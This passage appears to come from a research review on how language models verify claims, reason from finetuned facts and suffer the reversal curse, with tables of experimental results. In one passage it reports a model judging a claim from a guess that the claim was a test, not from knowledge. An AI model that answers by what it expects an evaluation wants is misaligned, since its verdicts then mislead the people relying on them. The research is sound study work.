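A positive result means that the verdicts are more accurate than that simple rule. Take a model that accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones. If half of all claims are false, then $\alpha = 0.5$ and

$$U'_V = (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8) - 0.5 = 0.35$$

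If only one claim in ten is false, then $\alpha = 0.1$ and

$$U'_V = (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8) - 0.9 = -0.01$$

The model hasn't changed, but it is now slightly less accurate than a rule that accepts every claim. When $\alpha = 0.1$, even if the model caught every false claim, it would have to accept more than 88.9% of the true ones to beat that rule.

The formula counts every mistake equally, which doesn't suit a search for deception. A checker that accepts everything scores zero at $\alpha = 0.1$, the same as the baseline, but it never catches a lie. If missing a false claim does nine times as much harm as challenging a true one, the two kinds of error carry equal weight at $\alpha = 0.1$, as they do in the unweighted formula at $\alpha = 0.5$. That weighting might be reasonable for someone screening documents for fraud, but it would produce far too many false alarms for someone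 answering everyday questions.

### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, so they chose real facts that people write about more or less often: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made the false claims by slightly changing the true numbers, for example by moving an index value by up to 2%. The table shows averages over the three topics with reasoning effort set to low.

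| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted true claims | Rejected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better at accepting true claims than at rejecting false ones. If only one claim in ten were false, all six models would be less accurate than a rule that accepts every claim.

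These averages are weak evidence that the models can recognise facts they can't state. If GPT 5.4 could judge only the 45% of facts it could state, and guessed on the rest, it would get $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 72.5\%$ of its verdicts right. Its actual average over true and false claims was 73%. The same calculation comes within about two points of the actual average for every other model except Nano, which did worse than guessing.

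Better evidence comes from particular topics and years. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its average accuracy at judging scores was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by knowing half the scores and guessing on the rest. Across the three topics, verification generally became reliable at an earlier year than generation did, and that year was earlier for topics with more coverage. For lottery numbers, verification and generation never both became reliable.

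The researchers illustrate the NBA figures with a dispute between Alice, who has the right score for a game, and Bob, who has a wrong one. If the model judges each score separately and its two verdicts are independent, these are the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
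| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Asking the model whether each of the two scores is true therefore identifies the correct one much more often than asking it for the score. It also reveals some of the model's uncertainty, because accepting or rejecting both scores suggests that the model doesn't know.

Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models made independent mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false NBA score in 17.2% of cases, more than twice the rate expected from independent mistakes.

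Raising reasoning effort from low to medium didn't make the models much better either. It left generation almost unchanged and mainly shifted how readily they accepted claims. GPT 5.4 Mini's acceptance of true claims rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead accepted fewer true claims and rejected more false ones. Calderon and colleagues found much larger benefits, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and their Wikipedia facts offer more to reason about than a closing price does.

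Models reached some verdicts without relying on the fact. Several declined to state lottery numbers they didn't know, but none declined to judge a claim about those numbers. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts like this one usually match the records, and accepted the claim. In another, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up as a test, and rejected the claim. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell these from verdicts based on memory.

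The researchers also looked for signs of the multi-verse state using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart. They told the models that a song had held a particular position in a given week. Some of the false claims named a random song from near the top of the chart, while others named the song that had held that position a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected claims about these songs from nearby weeks less often. In a statistical model that accounted for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs from the week before or after.

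That is consistent with models retaining old answers after an update, but a vague memory for dates would produce the same errors. A model that remembers a song at number three in the spring, but not the exact week, will also accept that position for neighbouring weeks. The effect also appeared for later weeks, and in Gemini 3 Flash it was about as strong as for earlier ones. This suggests that confusion over dates explains at least part of the result.

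### Why the two sets of findings are compatible

Allen-Zhu and Li found models that could state a fact but not answer a yes-or-no question about it, while Davidson and colleagues found models that could answer a yes-or-no question about a fact before they could state it. Both findings can be right because the questions required different computations and the models answered under different conditions.

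A model only has to match the claim with sentences it has read to judge whether Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, but to judge whether Anya was born in an even month, it has to recall a month that the question doesn't mention and check whether it is even. The models judging Hoibalbali could also reason before answering, while models failed on birth months and university subjects when they had to answer immediately. The results of Lin and colleagues help separate the effects of these two differences.

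| | Answers at once | Reasons or writes the fact first |
|---|---|---|
| Match the claim with a trained sentence | Picks the right option 65–78% of the time if the name came first in training; guessing gives 25% (Lin and colleagues) | Verifies facts before it can state them (Davidson and colleagues) |
| Work something out from the fact | 53.9% on comparing two subjects; guessing gives 50.5% (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 99.6% on the same comparison (Allen-Zhu and Li) |

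Matching can work without reasoning, at least for facts taught in a suitable order, but working something out usually needs it. The comparison is rough, because the top left cell comes from multiple-choice questions and the models in the bottom row were trained only on biographies. Davidson and colleagues did not test their finetuned models without reasoning, so it is unclear whether verification would still come first if the models had to answer immediately.

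Reasoning helps only if the model recalls the right fact. When Lin and colleagues had four of their models write down a fact before choosing, all four became better at picking the description of a named person. Llama-2 7B improved from 65.3% to 97.3%. But all four became worse at picking a name to fit a description, and Llama-2 13B fell from 70.3% to 48.9%. The question in the first task contains only one name, so the model can recall that person's description. The second task offers four names, and the model may settle on the wrong one as soon as it starts to write.

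A claim about a named thing resembles the first task. "Insulin raises blood sugar" gives the model one term to start from and directly contradicts the definition, so a model might well reject it without reasoning. The report in which a nurse gives insulin to raise low blood sugar also names insulin, but the model has to work out that the insulin would lower it further, the opposite of what the nurse intended. Asking the model to write down what insulin does before it judges the report should help most with claims of this kind.

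## Training on documents and testing for unstated consequences

To reject the claim that a nurse gave insulin to raise a patient's low blood sugar, a model has to infer the mistake from other things it has learned, because definitions of insulin don't mention that case. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion at test time from facts that the model saw in training but not in the prompt. The experiments in this section train models on documents that state a fact, then test whether they can infer something that follows from it.

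### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned models on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to questions about a country with its international calling code. The researchers then asked the models in English how Pangolin would answer "What's the weather like today?" The prompt didn't mention German, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. To pass, they had to apply the description by replying in German, not just repeat it.

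At first, the training text contained one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. After finetuning on this text, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% on 100 questions per chatbot, compared with 2% before finetuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17%. They also added three more chatbots whose descriptions came with examples of their answers, so the model could learn that a description predicts behaviour. The examples did not help without paraphrases, but when the training data included both, larger models did better than smaller ones.

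Acting on a description was harder than recalling it. With enough training text, even the smallest models could state a chatbot's task when the question was worded in a new way, but they improved less at performing the task. The weights therefore stored the description, and some prompts could elicit it. When asked to act as the chatbot, the models either did not recall the description or recalled it without using it.

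A fact that a model seldom uses can still affect its behaviour after further training. Berglund and colleagues started with a LLaMA-7B model trained on text about Pangolin, then trained it further by rewarding its replies to a prompt that asked for a film review. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a reply in German earned 10. After 500 steps, the model replied in German 88% of the time and its average reward was 9.16. A second model, whose training text had left out Pangolin, never received the bonus and levelled off at 0.94. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) similarly reports that finetuning a model on one of a character's behaviours can bring out another if the model has already been trained on documents about that character. A test run straight after training on a misleading document may therefore miss the document's effect.

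### Which source a model repeats

Real training text contradicts itself, so Berglund and colleagues also tested what GPT-3 learns when two sources disagree. They invented two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", which gave different descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description that matched one of the two. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

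| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned from the two sources' records that they differed in reliability, although the training text never described either as reliable. It then applied this difference to chatbots for which it had no other evidence.

This could protect a model against falsehoods from a source that is often wrong, but it could also make the model more likely to accept a lie from a source that is usually accurate. The test measured only whether models stated the descriptions. When the researchers asked models to act on the more reliable source's descriptions, early results were inconclusive. They did not test whether the model would reject the BusinessNews version. It might accept both versions, like the models in the previous section that gave the updated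 answer when asked but still approved the old one.

### Conclusions that need two facts

Many false claims contradict a definition only when combined with a second fact. In a harder version of the chatbot test, the prompt asked for "Latent's AI assistant", and separate documents reported that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best model scored 9%. The researchers still count this result as evidence of out-of-context reasoning because, with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most questions.

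*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found no such ability. The researchers invented people with names like ReverentDawn, gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010, and finetuned models until the models correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the trained facts. They then asked the models to draw conclusions that required two of those facts. The table shows results for Llama-2 13B.

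| Facts in training | Question | Guessing | After finetuning | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of A and B | Do A and B share a birth year? | 50.0% | 50.8% | 100.0% |
| A's birth year; A and B share one | When was B born? | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| A and B share a birth year; so do A and C | Do B and C share a birth year? | 50.0% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

The pattern was the same in harder versions, which asked who was older or added a year, and in four other open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text made almost no difference. Adding 10,000 examples of the required inference about other people also made almost no difference, and the three scores were then 56%, 7.5% and 59.5%.

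Hu and colleagues trained the model to write the facts out before answering. It then judged 93.5% of the shared birth years correctly, but it stayed near chance on the other two questions because it never recalled the right linking person. The researchers connect this to the reversal curse, since the question starts from B while the training facts start from A. The format of the training text may also have contributed. In their example, the model learns that two people share a birth year from a yes-or-no question that names both, so it gets little practice at supplying one name from the other.

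The same study trained language models on facts about people under their English names, along with translations of the names, and then asked for the birth years in nine other languages. The average score was 9.6%, compared with 5% for guessing. The score was highest in German, at 18%, perhaps because the German names looked similar to the English ones (XenoGlimmer became XenoSchimmer).

These results are consistent with GPT-3's 17% score as a chatbot, because that test required only one new fact, but they suggest that the 9% figure may not be robust.

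Larger models have the same difficulty when both facts are new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts. Both models combined the facts well when they could write out their reasoning, but failed when they had to answer immediately. To the researchers' surprise, they had some success without written reasoning when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. This suggests that models can reason with finetuned facts, since otherwise one finetuned fact should have been enough to cause failure.

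Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small models from scratch on symbolic facts such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and on the combined result for some pairs. The models learned to combine new pairs if the second fact had appeared in some combination during training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted. The first fact did not need to have appeared in a combination.

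Suppose finetuning teaches a model that a new drug is a form of insulin, and a document claims that the drug raises blood sugar. To notice the conflict, the model has to combine the new fact with the well-known fact that insulin lowers blood sugar. It has probably used the well-known fact as the second step in many inferences during pretraining, so it should have a better chance of noticing the conflict than if the drug belonged to a class it had also just learned about.

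Some recent models can combine two familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. These two facts seldom appear together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such questions and 34% of questions that needed three facts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. The test used facts the models already knew, so it doesn't show whether they could do the same with facts from a recent finetuning.

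Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help either. In a later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named another person born in the same year as each of them. When the models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group immediately, the best were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage over guessing. The perfect score in the table above may be partly due to an easier prompt. If that prompt held only the two facts the question needed, the model had only one year to choose from.

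### Stating a fact or referring to it

Paraphrases helped GPT-3 act on the chatbot descriptions, but Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that ten wordings of each fact were not enough. They suspected that models learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. A model trained on many sentences containing "Andoria", "capital" and "Copperton" can answer a direct question by completing the pattern.

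To test this, they invented 20 countries, each with a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. They taught the same facts through two kinds of text: narrative text, which stated each fact directly in ten wordings, and referencing text, which only pointed to the answer. For example, one referencing passage gives Copperton the colour green and three other cities different colours, then adds that Andoria's capital is green. The colours change from passage to passage, so the model can't predict the text from word pairings alone. Other passages set multiple-choice questions and give only the letter of the right answer.

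The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Example | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect question | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
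| Two-step question | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A developer who asked only direct questions would see no difference between the two models. The two-step score is the most impressive because neither text mentions a country and an animal together. Gemma 7B showed the same pattern, scoring 36.2% after training on narrative text and 81.2% after training on referencing text.

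The multiple-choice score is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is meaningless for a model trained on multiple-choice passages, since it has practised the format. The reversed questions also differ from those about the invented celebrities, because both kinds of text sometimes put the answer before the thing it describes. That probably explains why training on narrative text gave a score of 52.5% rather than close to zero.

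The researchers also measured whether the models took any notice of the word "not":

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should give a ratio well above 1. After training on narrative text, the ratio was close to 1, so the models were about as likely to continue with "Copperton" whether the sentence stated the fact or denied it. The ratio was clearly higher after training on referencing text. This is close to a test of rejection, and it suggests that a model can answer every direct question about a definition without distinguishing the definition from its denial.

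The advantage was smaller for real facts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on recent additions to Wikipedia and asked it questions that took several steps to answer. The model scored 27.4% before training, 61.3% after training on ordinary statements of the facts and 74.6% after training on referencing text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 77.9% after training on ordinary statements and 85.7% after training on referencing text.

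Narrative text can work somewhat better without being rewritten. After one round of training, Zhang and colleagues restored the upper two-thirds of the network's layers to their original state and trained again on the same text. The two-step score on the invented facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. They propose that the model stores the word pairings mostly in those layers, which leaves it with nothing more to learn from the text.

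Referencing text may also help because every passage puts the right answer beside wrong ones, and the model can predict the ending only by telling them apart. The model therefore practices comparing a candidate answer with a stored fact, which predicting a plain statement never requires.

### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Most comparisons between context and training give the model different amounts of information in each case. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, on a collection of documents with placing the same collection in its prompt. The researchers shortened only the largest collections for the prompt.

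When the invented celebrities were in its prompt, the model almost always preferred the right name for a description. After finetuning, it almost never did, even though there were only three wrong names to choose from. Lin and colleagues' finetuned models were much better at picking the right name from four, probably because the question listed all four names and the model could start from those. Lampinen and colleagues instead measured how likely the model was to produce each name without showing it the options, which brings back the reversal problem.

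Their largest collection, which resembles a set of definitions, describes 110 categories of animals and objects. It keeps their real-world relations but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. If the documents state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model should conclude that gruds are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals. The wrong options were hard to dismiss because each was true of something else in the collection.

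Finetuning worked better here than on the celebrities. The model reversed some statements correctly, perhaps because other facts in the collection pointed to the same conclusion. A model that has read that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which helps it infer that eagles are birds. Real definitions have this kind of support, so results for isolated invented facts may make models look worse than they are. The model still did better with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning, both on reversals and on conclusions that joined two facts.

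One group of questions stayed hard, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped. These questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the larger category each belonged to, so the model had to infer everything else. This is much like learning from a dictionary that insulin is a hormone and having to work out what must be true of it.

Lampinen and colleagues propose working out the consequences before training. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also asked it to read the whole collection and write down what followed from each document. They then added these inferences to the finetuning text. Scores improved on all the main collections and often exceeded those of the model that had the documents in its prompt. The gains also held for a smaller version of Gemini.

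Besides requiring computation, the method trains the model on any mistakes it makes while writing inferences. Chaudhry and colleagues later found that the benefit may also be limited to the documents the method covers.

### Facts that no document states

In the experiments so far, some document states or points to each fact that the model needs. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a test without such documents. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The distances fit only Paris, which no document names. When asked to identify the hidden city, the models were right 56% of the time on average across the five cities tested. They also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The models answered without writing any reasoning.

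With up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. This seems to conflict with the results of Lampinen and colleagues, who used very different tasks. Their documents stated the facts in words, whereas here the model had to locate a city immediately from noisy distances. The researchers who tested GPT-3.5 had also chosen tasks to show what finetuning can do, and had not tried to improve the results from prompts.

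In another task, the training text gave only inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as $x + 14$. The models could often state the function's definition and work backwards from an output to the input, an order absent from the training text. The researchers suggest that the models already knew how to invert such functions from pretraining. Pretraining gives no similar help in connecting an invented film to its invented director. The models did much worse at combining learned functions. They scored only 6 points above the baseline when applying one function to the result of another, and 20 points above it when adding or subtracting functions.

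Models can also describe their own training in this way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained only on examples of insecure code and could then state that the code it writes is insecure. Searching the training text for a definition may therefore miss something the model has learned. Such knowledge could help a model reject a false claim that no training document addressed.

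### Learning to run a program from its code

A program's code is a kind of definition, since it determines the output for every input. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can run a program after seeing only its code in training. The researchers first finetuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on the code of 100 short arithmetic programs and worked examples of running them. They then trained it on the code of 100 other programs, without examples, and asked it for the outputs of these new programs.

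The model answered 37% of the questions correctly. Either stage of training alone had little or no effect, so the model had to be trained to turn code into behaviour before it could use new code. After that, training on a program's code worked about as well as training on 100 examples of its outputs. Varying the text around the code was again essential. Code also worked better than an English description of the same program, though the advantage was smaller for larger models. The model was still more reliable when the code was in its prompt.

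Practice helped far more in this experiment than in the one by Hu and colleagues, where 10,000 examples of inferences had little effect. This may be because their model had to find two separate facts, while a model running a program needs only one piece of code, but the experiments also differ in their models and training.

### What kind of text makes a fact usable

A developer who wants a model to use a new definition should train it on text that puts the definition in many wordings and in both orders, rather than repeating a single clear statement. The text should also include passages in which the model has to tell the right answer from plausible wrong ones, and it should spell out important consequences, for example that giving insulin to someone with low blood sugar would lower it further. Practice at using other definitions may also help, at least when the task needs only one new fact.

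Spelling out consequences is the most dependable of these methods, but it works partly by removing the need to infer them. Once the text states what insulin does to a patient with low blood sugar, the nurse's mistake contradicts something the model has read. A developer can't write out every consequence in advance, and someone trying to deceive the model can look for one that is missing. When a consequence is missing, the model will do best if it writes down the relevant facts before it answers or has them in its prompt.

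Most of these experiments required models to answer in German, name a city, run a program or prefer one of several options, rather than reject a claim. Only the birth-year questions from Hu and colleagues required a "no" when the facts did not support a claim. The finetuned models did no better than guessing on these questions unless they first wrote out the two birth years, and the study does not report separate scores for true and false claims. The negation ratio comes closest to testing whether a model distinguishes a fact from its denial, but it measures how the model completes a sentence, not whether it would reject one.

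## Theory and measurements inside the network

The experiments so far recorded what models answered after training, but they don't explain why a model that has learned to produce a description from a name can't produce the name from the description. Researchers have looked for the reason in networks small enough to analyse mathematically, and have taken measurements inside larger ones. Their findings also suggest which false claims a stored definition can help a model reject.

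### One weight for each ordered pair

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, start from a model that reads one word and predicts the next. In its simplest form, it has a separate weight $W_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of words, and the probability of word $j$ after word $i$ is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{W_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{W_{ik}}}$$

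A training step on $i$ followed by $j$, with learning rate $\eta$, raises $W_{ij}$ by $\eta\,(1 - P(j \mid i))$ and lowers every other weight $W_{ik}$ in the same row by $\eta\,P(k \mid i)$. It does not change any other row, including the one that holds $W_{ji}$.

Suppose the vocabulary is "insulin", "glucagon", "lowers" and "raises", and all the weights start at zero, so every word has a probability of 25% after every other. One step on "insulin" followed by "lowers", with $\eta = 1$, gives these weights:

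| Input word | insulin | glucagon | lowers | raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| glucagon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lowers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| raises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "lowers" after "insulin" is now 48%, and it rises to 92% after ten steps. The probability of "insulin" after "lowers" depends only on the third row, so it stays at 25% no matter how long training lasts.

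A training objective that rewarded both orders would fix this, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would also teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

They prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind most language models. Its training text gives some pairs in both orders, so it could in principle learn that the two relations are inverses. Under their assumptions, when a pair appears in only one order, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that order but never exceeds chance in the other. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one. It did no better than guessing on those 60 pairs in the missing order, and the corresponding weights stayed close to zero.

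The same mathematics covers conclusions that need two facts. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" raises the weights from A to B and from B to C, but not the weight from A to C. The one-layer model therefore has to write out B before it can reach C, as the finetuned models in the previous section often did.

### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, no two pairs of words share a weight, so training it to reverse a thousand other pairs would not help it reverse this one. A real network uses shared weights to make its predictions and could learn a general rule.

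Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that ordinary transformers do learn the rule when each person or thing has a single vector of its own instead of a name made of tokens. They trained the models on facts in both orders for one group of entities and in only one order for a second group, then tested the second group in the missing order. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 means it always ranked second.

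This seems to conflict with the 24-layer result, since those entities were also single tokens. The amount of training may explain the difference. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for three million steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 140 pairs.

In ordinary text, models read and write names, and Wang and Sun propose two ways in which this gets in the way. A network represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name, but in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and it may never connect the two. Learning about one person can also disturb what the network holds about another. If $a$ and $b$ are the network's representations of two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of activity that their names produce, a simplified training step changes $a$ by

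$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error. The first term is the intended change. The second comes from the other person, and it grows as the two names produce more similar activity.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts representations instead of tokens, and specified where in the network to find them. The model could reverse facts, but did steadily worse as more people shared a first or last name. They still present both causes as conjectures.

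### The identity bridge

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues described a way to strengthen the reverse link without training on the reversed fact. They took facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and added sentences that connect each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

They can help because many settings of the weights fit the same training text, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours some over others. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, it favours a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to be lower when the rows resemble each other. For example, in a simplified case with one couple, the rows stand for the person in the question and the columns for the person in the answer, with Alice before Bob in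 both. No training sentence determines $x$, the weight from Bob to Alice.

$$\text{facts only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with the bridge: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of the left matrix is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. The norm of the right matrix is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x = 1$. With the bridge, the simplest solution therefore also links Bob to Alice.

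Ma and colleagues prove the full result for two or more couples. After training on the facts alone, the model gives every wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife. With the bridge, it gives the correct wife the highest score. The proof holds attention fixed, which is the part of a transformer that determines how much each word influences a prediction. It also assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". This builds in the fact that the two relations are inverses, which a real model would have to learn in pretraining.

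They then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 100 randomly matched couples and, separately, on 100 pairs of parents and children. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero with the facts alone and rose to almost 50% with the bridge. Ma and colleagues report 40% in the abstract of the conference version.

The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in the real model. The successful method used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each fact six times. That wording is much closer to the reversed question because it trains the model to name Alice as the wife of a man whom other sentences identify as Bob.

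The models also learned to copy the name in the question, so they often answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. This habit appeared within a few training steps, faded, and then slowly returned. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when one-token numbers replaced the names to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Many technical terms are longer than three tokens, so the recipe in its present form may not help much with definitions.

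### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA, learn by filling in hidden words. In the toy model's terms, hiding "lowers" in "insulin lowers" trains the weight from "insulin" to "lowers", while hiding "insulin" trains the reverse weight. A model that predicts only from left to right is never trained to predict "insulin" from the "lowers" that follows it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this explanation is incomplete. A model that trains on "Alice's child is Bob" with "Alice" hidden learns to fill a gap to the left of "Bob". The question "Bob's parent is who?" has the same clue and the same answer, but the gap is now on the right. A full explanation must also show how learning transfers from one arrangement to the other.

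In a one-layer diffusion model, the clue $B$ at position $j$ adds this amount to the score of the answer $A$ at the hidden position $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} \times Y_{A,B}$$

The stored weight $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly $B$ predicts $A$. Unlike the attention $\alpha_{ij}$, it does not depend on the words' positions, as long as the network encodes only the distance and direction between words. Training with the gap on the left raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the reversed question uses the same weight, provided the model attends enough to $B$ in its new position. The paper proves that attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together under certain statistical assumptions. It does not claim that these assumptions hold for practical models.

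The researchers tested this by training one-layer models on letter pairs in a single order. The diffusion model got 34–56% right in the reverse order, depending on the length of the sequence, while a left-to-right model got 0%. Then they changed only how the diffusion model encodes position. In sequences of ten letters and placeholders, accuracy in the reverse order was:

| How the model encodes position | Reverse accuracy |
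|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions, which mix position into the stored weight | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates vectors according to distance | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention | 99.8% |

The theory predicts this ranking, and all three versions scored at least 98% in the trained order. The evidence from a full-size model is weaker. When the researchers finetuned LLaDA on facts about parents and children in one order, the probability of the right answer to reversed questions rose steadily but stayed below the probability for questions in the trained order.

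The account does not explain how a model learns that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations, or when it will wrongly reverse a statement such as "insulin is a hormone".

### Two directions, two entries

A model that answers correctly in both directions might store one fact that it can read either way, or two separate associations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of each and compared the Gemma model described earlier with BERT-Large, an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

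Both models could reverse facts only if training sometimes required them to predict the source, the entity that came first in the original fact. This held on all three datasets where the researchers tested it. On a dataset of symbolic facts, they then varied which parts of each fact they hid. For a left-to-right model that saw each fact masked and then in full, hiding the source at least some of the time was nearly enough for reversal. A BERT-style model succeeded reliably only when the researchers hid both the source and the target.

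They also measured activations just before the model answered. If the model stored a single fact, one might expect the activations for "A, so B" and "B, so A" to be more alike than those for two unrelated facts. In both models, the activations for the two directions were far apart.

The activations for a fact and its reversal could be far apart and still have a regular relationship, such as the same shift from every fact to its reversal. To look for such a relationship, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations, to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. For Gemma, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same source.

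These results fit separate storage but don't prove it. As Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated connection between the two directions. The measuring point also matters. Because one question leads to B and the other to A, the activations just before the answer would have to differ even if both answers drew on a single fact earlier in the network. Finding a pattern with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers need to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

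Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact by altering a small part of a model's weights. They edited the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream and tested them on BAKE, a benchmark that *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced to check edited facts in both directions.

| Edit | LLaDA, reversed questions | Dream, reversed questions |
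|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Original direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |

An edit in the original direction had almost no effect on answers to reversed questions, even though diffusion models can learn from text on both sides. This is better evidence for separate entries than the probes provide, though it comes from a different type of model.

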